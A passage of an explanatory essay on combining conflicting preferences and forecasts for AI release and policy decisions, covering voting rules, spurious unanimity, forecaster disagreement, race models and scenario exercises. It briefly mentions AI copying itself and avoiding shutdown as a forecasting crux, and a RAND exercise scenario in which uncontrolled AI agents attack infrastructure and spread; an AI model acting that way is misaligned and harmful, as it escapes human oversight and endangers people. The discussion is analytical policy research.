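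A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible answers that no other set beats in average pairwise votes. But a result that is good for the whole population may be poor for a particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore let a model respond differently to different groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, this reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

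### From a model's answers to a release decision

Some of these lessons also apply to the company's decision. A vote doesn't show how strongly the parties feel, whether they are comparing answers or release plans. In both cases, Borda's method is sensitive to near-copies of an option, and whoever chooses the participants influences the result.

The best remedies are harder to apply here because they rely on a model giving many answers. Brodkey and colleagues point out that if half of users want one answer and half want another, any fixed policy satisfies only half of them on average, while a model that recognises the two groups can satisfy everyone. The company cannot release its model for the growth party and withhold it for the caution party, because an attacker with access could harm either. Stage and Shared treat users differently, but the parties disagree about those options too.

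Random choice also works differently for a one-time decision than for repeated ones. The maximal lottery gives Release, Stage and Hold a one-third chance each. A model that varied its answers this way over millions of conversations would give each group its preferred answer some of the time. A company that draws lots once gets a single result, which two of the three parties would still want to replace.

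The statistical guarantees also assume many people chosen independently, whereas the company has three organised parties. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that social choice could help decide "which systems we build in the first place", but focused on training and did not develop that idea.

### Lying and multiplying

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the risk of dishonest ratings with three people who rate an answer 3, 6 and 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 that person wants, but the median stays at 6. If people only want the final rating to be close to their own, using the median removes their incentive to lie.

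The parties in the running example care about which option wins, so a median does not protect the company from false scores. When the company takes the median of the average scores for the three original options, Stage wins with 55. The dispersal party prefers Release to Stage, so it could rate Release at 56 instead of its true 43.3. Release would then win with a median of 56.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, with *k* participants, any training method that never rewards lying may deliver only 1/*k* of the best achievable average, or a third with three participants. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But they also found that a single dishonest participant could make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Their own median-based method greatly reduces the incentive to lie, but only under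 extra assumptions about which outcomes are possible.

The company could make lying harder by hiding the rule or the other parties' scores. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to relying on obscurity for computer security. Hiding either would also give up the main advantage of an explicit rule, which is that people can inspect it.

A party that can increase its number of votes can gain influence without lying about its preferences. If the caution party split into two organisations with identical scores, its weight would double and Stage would beat Release and Hold. The company could avoid this by counting people instead of organisations, through a random sample or elected representatives. Conitzer and colleagues note that some of those affected, such as small children and animals, would need others to speak for them. Future generations would too, and *AI Research Considerations for Human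 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) counts them among those with a stake in preventing human extinction. Deciding how many votes these representatives should get is as hard as setting the original weights.

### Outvoting people who face irreversible harm

With equal weights and the three original options, Release wins even though the caution party gives it zero if the safeguards fail. People who lose an ordinary vote can hope to win the next one, but they may not get another chance after a disaster. A scale that stops at zero can also understate how bad a disaster would be. If the caution party could score that outcome at −20, Release would fall to 420 points and Stage would win with 425. But if the company allowed negative scores, each party would have a reason to score the outcomes it opposes as low as possible.

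A rule can protect minorities by maximising the sum of utilities only among options that keep everyone above a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that such a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested floors on 2,387 people's preferences between AI answers. Under both ordinary RLHF and maximising the sum alone, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because of a small number of the people it protected.

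In the running example, a floor of 20 in every future rules out all of the three original options except Stage, which lowers the total by 15 points out of 440. If Shared is available, the floor doesn't lower the total, because Shared meets it and already has the highest total.

The company would still have to decide which harms justify a floor. The caution party might want one only for disasters that a released model could cause. The growth party could reply that delaying the release also causes irreversible harm when patients die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped discover.

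## Do the parties to AI disputes disagree about facts or about values?

In the running example, better forecasts could rule out Release but could not end the dispute. No evidence about the three futures could settle the choice between Stage and Hold, because in every future the growth party prefers Stage and the dispersal party prefers Hold. They also disagree in every future about whether Shared is better than Stage and whether it is better than Hold.

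People who want the same outcomes and disagree only about facts can look for evidence. They can also adopt a plan whose next step depends on what they observe, without first settling who is right. People who want opposite outcomes need a compromise or a rule for deciding who loses.

Comparing the parties' scores for each future does not fully separate facts from values, because the scores can reflect beliefs that the list of futures leaves out. One example is the dispersal party's belief that narrow access would concentrate power.

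### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Parties can agree on a plan while disagreeing about both facts and values. Suppose a government proposes a costly programme to speed up AI. Party A hopes that AI will end up running most companies and public offices, and party B dreads this. Compared with no programme, A gains 10 if AI takes on this role and loses 10 if it does not, because A would consider the money wasted. B's gains and losses are reversed, because it wants better tools that stay under human control. A puts the probability that AI takes on this role at 90 percent, and B puts it at 10 percent. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so both approve.

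If they shared a probability *p*, A would expect 20*p* − 10 and B would expect 10 − 20*p*, which always add up to zero. The table shows the expected value of each party's stakes under each forecast.

| | By A's forecast (90%) | By B's forecast (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected gain | +8 | −8 |
| B's expected gain | −8 | +8 |

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. The poor country's people all want the bridge. Some want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring this about. The rest treasure that way of life, but think their country is too small to interest the neighbor's businesses, so they expect only a little extra convenience.

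Mongin argued that the organisation needs reasons for preferring the bridge, and that a bare preference is not a reason. It has to look at the people's own reasons, which conflict. Their agreement therefore gives it no case for or against building the bridge.

Such agreements arise easily. Suppose one plan yields outcome *c* if an event *E* happens and outcome *d* if it does not, while another plan does the reverse. For a person with probability *P* and utility *U*, the first plan is better by:

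[2*P*(*E*) − 1] × [*U*(*c*) − *U*(*d*)]

The product is positive for someone who thinks *E* likely and prefers *c*, because both brackets are positive, and also for someone who thinks *E* unlikely and prefers *d*, because both are negative. Mongin showed that, in standard expected utility theory, two people will agree spuriously in infinitely many cases if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

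Spurious agreement can also hide a joint loss. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and no duel at 0, so each will fight only if he puts his own chance of winning above five sixths. They cannot both be right, and under any shared probability their expected payoffs add up to −4.

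*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a reason for a government to second-guess a plan that everybody wants. People often trade because their tastes differ, and tastes cannot be wrong, but when they trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. Unanimity should therefore count only if some single belief could justify the plan for everyone. The AI programme fails this test because A gains only if the probability is above one half and B gains only if it is below.

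The conditional deal described earlier, in which AI speeds up if the safeguards pass a test and slows down if they fail, also depends on each side expecting the result it wants. The parties might still defend the deal as a fair way to break a deadlock, like tossing a coin, but they could not claim that both have good reason to expect to benefit from it.

A conditional plan is more likely to hold when the parties want the same action for each possible result. If both would release a model that passed the test and withhold one that failed, they could adopt the plan while disagreeing completely about which result is likely. Each would still support the plan's action if the other's forecast proved right.

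### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Spurious unanimity also weakens Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler pointed out that his framework assumes everyone faces the same lotteries and agrees on their probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that the argument fails when people's beliefs differ, and Mongin later proved a more general version of their result.

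The theorem concerns an observer who maximizes expected utility, as the individuals do, and respects every unanimous preference. If the individuals differ enough in beliefs and values, the observer must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities entirely. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no such observer can exist.

Suppose each party also loses 1 point from the AI programme, whatever happens. Each still expects to gain 7 points and approves. An observer who weights the parties equally and uses any single probability will calculate a total loss of 2 points, and so must reject a programme that both parties want. Gilboa and colleagues mention a similar case by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which every expert prefers one option but the experts' average probabilities and average utilities favor another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

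Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoided the impossibility by requiring society to respect unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved. They proved that a society meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, though the two sets of weights can differ.

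In the running example, the company could therefore give every party an equal say about what is good and still trust some forecasts more than others. Suppose the growth and dispersal parties each put the chance of failing safeguards at 10 percent, the caution party puts it at 60 percent, and all three split the rest evenly between the other futures. If the parties' scores count equally, Shared beats Release when the chance of failure is above about 21 percent. If their forecasts also count equally, the average is about 27 percent and Shared wins. If the caution party's forecast counted half as much as each of the others, the average would drop to 20 percent and Release would win by one point.

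Averaging forecasts can go wrong when people have seen different evidence, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without telling each other the color. An observer then asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Anyone who drew a white ball will answer 10 percent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white one. If both answer 10 percent, any average of their answers is 10 percent too. But both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

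*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection, that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition can force society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after properly pooling their private information. An AI company therefore has a reason to have the parties exchange evidence before it averages anything. For example, a developer may know how its safeguards performed in testing, while a hospital may know how quickly it can repair its software.

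### Beliefs as ranges

The parties may not have precise probabilities to average. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. It compares the problem to rolling a die that has a star on one side and may have one on any of three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six.

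Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, worked out how to combine such ranges. In their framework, a person clearly prefers one policy to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every probability the person finds plausible. They then studied two conditions on society's preferences.

The stronger condition requires society to follow every clear preference that all individuals share. Danan and colleagues proved that society may then use only probabilities that everyone it gives any weight to considers plausible. Suppose the French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under some policy between 10 and 50 percent, and the British government puts it between 40 and 60 percent. A European decision maker who gives weight to both must use a probability between 40 and 50 percent. If the two ranges did not overlap, the decision maker would have to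 give one government no weight.

The weaker condition applies only when everyone values the policies' possible outcomes the same way. Society may then use any weighted average of probabilities that somebody finds plausible, which here is anything from 10 to 60 percent. The rule still works if the ranges do not overlap, but it often leaves policies unranked.

To apply both conditions to the choice between Release and Shared, suppose the growth party puts the chance that safeguards fail at 5 to 30 percent, the caution party at 25 to 70 percent and the dispersal party at 10 to 40 percent. All three ranges include 25 to 30 percent. Shared becomes better than Release at 21 percent, so the stronger condition leads to Shared. Under the weaker condition, the company could use the full range from 5 to 70 percent, which spans that threshold, so neither option is clearly better.

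These theorems assume that all parties agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes, so they do not cover two parties who care only about the speed of AI and want opposite speeds. Most real parties share some preferences. For example, hardly anyone wants an attack on a hospital.

Later work suggests that overlapping ranges are a fragile basis for agreement. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) modeled people who regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. He proved that a planner who respects every unanimous preference must again ignore somebody unless everyone shares a *most* plausible probability. Two people with best guesses of 20 and 21 percent are enough to cause the problem, however similar their ranges.

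Agreement can be spurious even when the parties assign the same range of probabilities to each outcome. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example of a reform from which Ann would gain 30 points in one state of the world and lose 70 in the other, while Bob's results are the reverse. Both think that each state has a probability between 20 and 80 percent. Neither can say that the status quo is clearly at least as good, because each would expect to gain 10 points from the reform if their own good state had a probability of 80 percent. Yet together they would lose 40 points in either state. Parties who agree that there is "no clear case for waiting" on AI may likewise be relying on different parts of a range they share.

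### What separates worried and unworried forecasters

Some of the best evidence on what drives disagreement about AI risk comes from projects that asked opposing forecasters to persuade each other. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) to discuss threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much.

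In a more focused study in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of AI causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants attributed their changes to something other than the discussions. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

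The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

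The small average can hide larger changes. In the researchers' example of a fairly informative question, a worried participant starts at 25 percent. One answer, which the participant considers 20 percent likely, would lower the estimate to about 6 percent. The other would raise it to about 30 percent. Such a question could still be useful as a signpost.

The two groups wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to lethal new technologies or to real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group's estimate seemed to depend much on AI's near-term economic effects, a common subject of debate. In a later project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI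 experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views.

Much of the 2023 disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the worried group noted how often the arrival of a more intelligent species had led to the extinction of others.

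People with very different forecasts can still favor similar policies. Many of the skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying should prompt the same response as a 25 percent chance. If others on both sides agree, they could support the same precautions, since they want to prevent the same disaster.

But the project could reveal little about conflicts of values. The institute chose participants because their probabilities differed, and asked them to find forecasting questions about an outcome that almost everyone fears. The worried group was also recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement, so its members' values may have been more alike than those of worried people in general.

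Newer work follows far more people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. By June 2026 the panel had reached its eighth wave, which was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Repeating the question makes it possible to see how forecasts change as AI advances. But the panel tracks what people expect, and two people with the same forecast may hope for opposite outcomes.

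Answers to a poll on whether AI development should speed up or slow down mix expectations with wishes. One person may want a slower pace because they think the safeguards are weak, and another because they dislike what AI would do to society even if it worked perfectly. Pollsters could distinguish the two by also asking what pace people would want if they were sure the safeguards would hold.

Track records do not yet show whose forecasts deserve more weight. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate overall. A company would need other evidence to discount the caution party's forecast.

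### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for values and facts in the arguments themselves. They used several language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's technology podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about the same risk and classified the points where each pair conflicted. They focused on root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved the others. The table gives the main types as percentages, and disagreements about definitions make up the rest.

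| Type of disagreement | Human extinction and similar risks | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Forecasts | 25.7 | 47.8 | 10.7 |
| Current facts | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Values | 11.1 | 6.7 | 33.4 |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that modifies itself, and that humanity might not recover from a single failure.

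OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio disagree about both facts and values. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help, which are questions that evidence could answer. They also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average requires urgent action for those it harms, which employment figures can't settle.

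Values played the largest part in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that these companions can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this, but thought real human contact was preferable. This debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the larger role of values was not statistically significant. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82 percent in the debate about extinction, which suggests that many speakers were discussing different questions.

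The method could miss conflicts over values because people often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, and 42.5 percent of the value premises they found were unstated. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The researchers also point out that the 2023 collaboration reached a similar conclusion, but this is weak support because that project was designed to find differences in forecasts.

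Podcast guests are also an unusual group, because the show favors scientific and technical arguments and few guests represent people who would lose work or live near a data centre. Koçak and colleagues do not claim to explain why speakers hold their views, so a dislike of rapid change could still contribute to a speaker's gloomy forecast. Their evidence suggests that prominent experts mostly *argue* about how AI will develop, but it is less informative about what the wider public wants.

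### Where the values themselves conflict

The dispute over whether it would be good for AI to succeed humanity looks like a real conflict of values. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and noted that not all of them would necessarily consider this bad. A reader replied that the question might cover very different futures, including ones where people follow AI advisers that serve their interests, slowly turn themselves into AI, or carefully choose AI successors.

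Some of this disagreement arises because people have different futures in mind, and a clearer question could remove it. Some of it may depend on whether AI systems can have experiences, since fewer people would want a future full of successors that feel nothing. But suppose two people agree that the successors will be conscious, wise and happy, and that humanity will fade away peacefully. If one sees this as a triumph and the other as a terrible loss, their disagreement is about values, since they expect the same future. Before agreeing on the facts, they might both have supported faster development, as parties A and B did.

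Disputes over who should hold power are harder to classify because they involve both facts and values. Evidence could show whether smaller rivals would catch up with the approved users under staged access, but not whether a government is a better holder of power than a company.

Rivals who each want the power for themselves have opposed goals, but better forecasts may still change what they do. Suppose two countries are considering a race to build the most powerful AI, and each assigns the duellists' values of 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not racing. If each is confident of winning, both will want to race. If they come to agree that the odds are even, each expects to lose 2 points by racing, so it would rather not race if it can trust the other to hold back. They would still disagree about which of them ought to lead.

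## Can AI futures be modelled well enough for these methods?

The running example has only three futures, and its scores are invented. To use MORDM for a real release, a company would need a computer model that could score thousands of futures. The model would have to run quickly, since a search can need millions of runs. It would also need levers that somebody controls, and metrics that each have a set direction, either higher is better or lower is better.

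The metrics are the easiest part, even when the parties want opposite things. A model can calculate how fast AI spreads, and each party can then decide whether faster or slower is better. Levers are harder because, although a company controls its own release date and a government controls its export rules, nobody sets the pace of the whole industry.

The biggest gap is in the relationships between levers and results. The lake model tracks the phosphorus entering and leaving the water, and hydrologists can check river models against decades of records. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found much less to rely on for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Only a few models of progress toward AGI exist. Single teams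 or individuals usually build them, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results. Estimates of some key inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, span orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues compare the field to the early days of climate projection.

### Proposals to use RDM and MORDM

Advocates of these methods have suggested starting with an agent-based model, in which many simulated actors follow their own rules and affect one another. For AI policy, the actors would include governments, companies, civil society groups and users, and the policy levers might include transparency rules and funding for safety research. Analysts would then apply the usual MORDM steps to this model.

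Another suggestion is to model more practical questions, such as what to do if China blockaded Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The best response might depend on whether the factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips, and what the Dutch government does about exports of chipmaking machines. Five such factors with four possibilities each give 1,024 combinations, far more than a workshop could discuss. Several institutes could adapt one shared model, which would save money but could also lead them all to overlook the same things.

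*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use RDM to choose which capabilities to build before an AI crisis. It proposes favoring capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that offer cheap protection against the worst ones. It also argues that governments need little new for this, only a broad and representative set of AI scenarios. That seems optimistic, since people who disagree about how AI will develop will probably also disagree about which scenarios are representative.

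None of these proposals comes with results. Nobody seems to have published an RDM or MORDM study of policy for advanced AI.

### Models of an AI race

Economists have built models that such a study could use. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three companies from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. More capability research gets a company to the end sooner, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. The monthly risk is:

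*risk* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *speed*] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the level of capability, *h* is the danger of having a model that capable, *k* is the danger of moving to an untested level, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level but also means spending longer at each level. Whether delay reduces total risk depends on how fast safety knowledge grows, and if it did not grow at all, delay would only add danger.

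The companies race because the first to arrive has the best chance of a commercial prize, while each bears only part of the shared danger. Gan set the strength of this contest so that each company puts half its computing power into capability research. The table shows what happens if all three companies, or only one, lower that share. The times for 5 and 10 percent come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.

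| Share for capability research | Months to the end point if all adopt it | Chance of catastrophe if all adopt it | Chance of catastrophe if only one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 28 | 52% | 68% |
| 5% | 33 | 40% | 65% |
| 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 57% |

If all three companies move together, the rows form a small Pareto set. Each row is slower and safer than the one above it, so a party that favours growth would prefer the top row and a party that favours caution the bottom one. The last column shows that a company that slows down alone achieves less than a third of the risk reduction of a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

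The lowest share in the table maximises the companies' joint payoff. That payoff leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else, so the model covers only part of what the growth and caution parties care about. The dispersal party might be interested in the result that if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

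The 75 percent chance of catastrophe is an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as an illustration. If racing carries a 25 percent chance instead, the best common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent and takes about 48 months by the same formula. A common rule greatly reduces the danger in both cases, but the explanation for the danger is less stable. By Gan's averaged measure, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule when the assumed chance is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent. If a full-speed transition would take less than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race.

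Gan mostly varied these inputs one at a time. An RDM analysis would vary them together over thousands of futures, then use scenario discovery to find the combinations in which a common rule does badly. Futures where the transition is short and safety knowledge grows slowly would be a good place to look, because the companies then learn little from delay and are exposed for longer.

An analyst could also check whether a conclusion holds across models with different structures. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also fixes the rate of safety learning and makes it the same for every player, and in Gan's main results safety knowledge grows at a constant rate. A conclusion that held in all three models could therefore still depend on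 the shared assumption that safety progresses at a fixed rate.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two countries would choose a moratorium over a race. In its model, a winner that observed the moratorium is certain to avoid catastrophe, while a winner that raced has an 85 percent chance of avoiding it. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

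To see how this works, suppose the countries are evenly matched, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a country that races while the other pauses wins 80 percent of the time. Its expected payoff from racing is:

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × (1 − *W*) = 0.88 − 0.2*W*

If both pause, each expects 1 − 0.5*W*. Racing against a paused rival is therefore better than pausing only if *W* is above 0.4. If the rival races, racing is better once *W* is above about 0.12. Between those values, each country wants to do whatever the other does. Both governments will pause if each puts the winner's advantage below 0.4 and trusts the other to pause, even if their exact estimates differ.

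### How safe should a self-driving car be?

The closest finished application of RDM to the release of an AI system is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how safe self-driving cars should be before companies may offer them to the public. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They simulated US road deaths over several decades in 500 futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved.

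Waiting for safer self-driving cars did not save more lives in the long run in any of the futures explored, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Cars that are even slightly safer than human drivers save some lives from the start. Waiting can save more lives only if the later cars are safe enough to make up for the lost years, and the early cars may also improve in the meantime.

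Kalra and Groves studied a much easier problem than releasing a powerful general model. They had one main metric, deaths, which everyone wants to reduce, and records of human driving gave them a baseline. Because a faulty car can kill only a few people at a time, regulators could also tighten the rules after early failures.

Companies have since released self-driving cars more gradually than the study's thresholds suggest, running their own fleets in parts of a few cities. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Its rival Waymo kept expanding. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving and reported about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries.

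Waymo's results suggest that companies could reach a high standard of safety on the streets they chose. They do not test the study's main conclusion, because regulators never allowed barely safer cars everywhere, and the fleets were too small to affect national road deaths much. The Cruise accident shows that a single crash can change the rules, a possibility that a model with a fixed release policy would leave out.

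### Scenarios, exercises and "no-regret" steps

Policy analysts lack models of this kind for advanced AI, so they mostly rely on small sets of scenarios. RAND also runs two-hour exercises called Day After AGI, in which 10 to 16 people usually play senior US security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players first respond without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

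The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack, and some of these were incompatible. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should prepare to counter Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to shut down networks. They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centers and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

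Exercises like this can improve the lists that an RDM analysis starts with. The players identified an important uncertainty, the source of the attack, and a missing lever, the ability to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them. But RDM tests a plan in many futures, whereas these runs put four groups through a single scenario. The runs show what the players wanted to do but provide little evidence about what would have worked. Smith and colleagues left judgments about the best policies to later analysis of more runs.

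Anyone who calls a step no-regret also needs to specify whose regret they mean. In the running example, Hold is a no-regret option for the dispersal party, but it is the option the growth party could regret most. Security officials might see little to regret in isolating a data center that a hospital depends on.

Broader strategy papers have a similar aim. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies, then propose several no-regret steps as a foundation for a national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that should be useful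 on any timeline, including technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems. These recommendations all seem sensible, but a plausible argument that a policy suits many futures is weaker evidence than a test that could have shown where it fails.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to a test. It describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but accidents and disruption do different amounts of damage. It argues that a country could overtake the first to develop advanced AI by limiting this damage, and gives the example of a runner-up whose costs are 5 percent lower.

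The table shows a version with invented numbers. Both countries gain 100 a year from advanced AI, but the runner-up starts ten years later.

| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | Years until the runner-up catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 800 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | About 11 |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

Limiting damage helps in every row, but far more when AI's costs are close to its benefits. If the protective measures cost 2 a year, the runner-up in the first row would never catch up. An analyst would have to include that cost before calling the measures robust.

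Jackson's futures exclude human extinction, and he deliberately ignores who gains and who loses within a country. These choices keep the scenarios simple, but they leave out the caution party's greatest fear and the dispersal party's main concern.

### What a model of AI may miss

An analyst can sample thousands of futures and still miss the one that happens, because sampling only covers factors that somebody has listed. In Gan's model, for instance, the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, so no choice of inputs could reveal a later disaster. Exercises and interviews with different groups can add missing factors, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

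Unlike phosphorus in a lake, people react to plans. Suppose a regulator required each of the three companies in Gan's model to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. The companies would respond by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to only 54 percent, whereas it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited capability research. Models can include such reactions, and Gan's is more useful because it does.

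People's reactions to forecasts are harder to include in a model. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the industry coordinated around. A published model that predicted a race between two countries could cause one if each country wants to race only when it expects the other to.

Extinction can make every other objective irrelevant. Suppose an analyst adds up expected losses and counts extinction as a million times worse than a year's delay. Reducing the chance of extinction by two in a million would then justify waiting a year, but nobody can estimate the chance that precisely.

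MORDM avoids this during the search by treating extinction as a separate objective, but the problem can return when analysts measure robustness. If every option leads to extinction in at least one future, a worst-case measure rates them all the same on that objective. A threshold may instead determine the choice by itself. If the parties required a chance of catastrophe of at most 10 percent, only the slowest row in the table for Gan's model would pass. If they allowed 45 percent, the row that takes 33 months would pass too. Leaving extinction out, as Jackson does, reveals how the options differ on the other objectives but disadvantages the caution party. An analyst could show the results with and without extinction.

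AI may also change faster than anyone can update a model of it. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited evidence that the length of research-like tasks that AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. By November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time on its largely software tasks was about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Sarma and colleagues also described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the benchmark's hardest tier.

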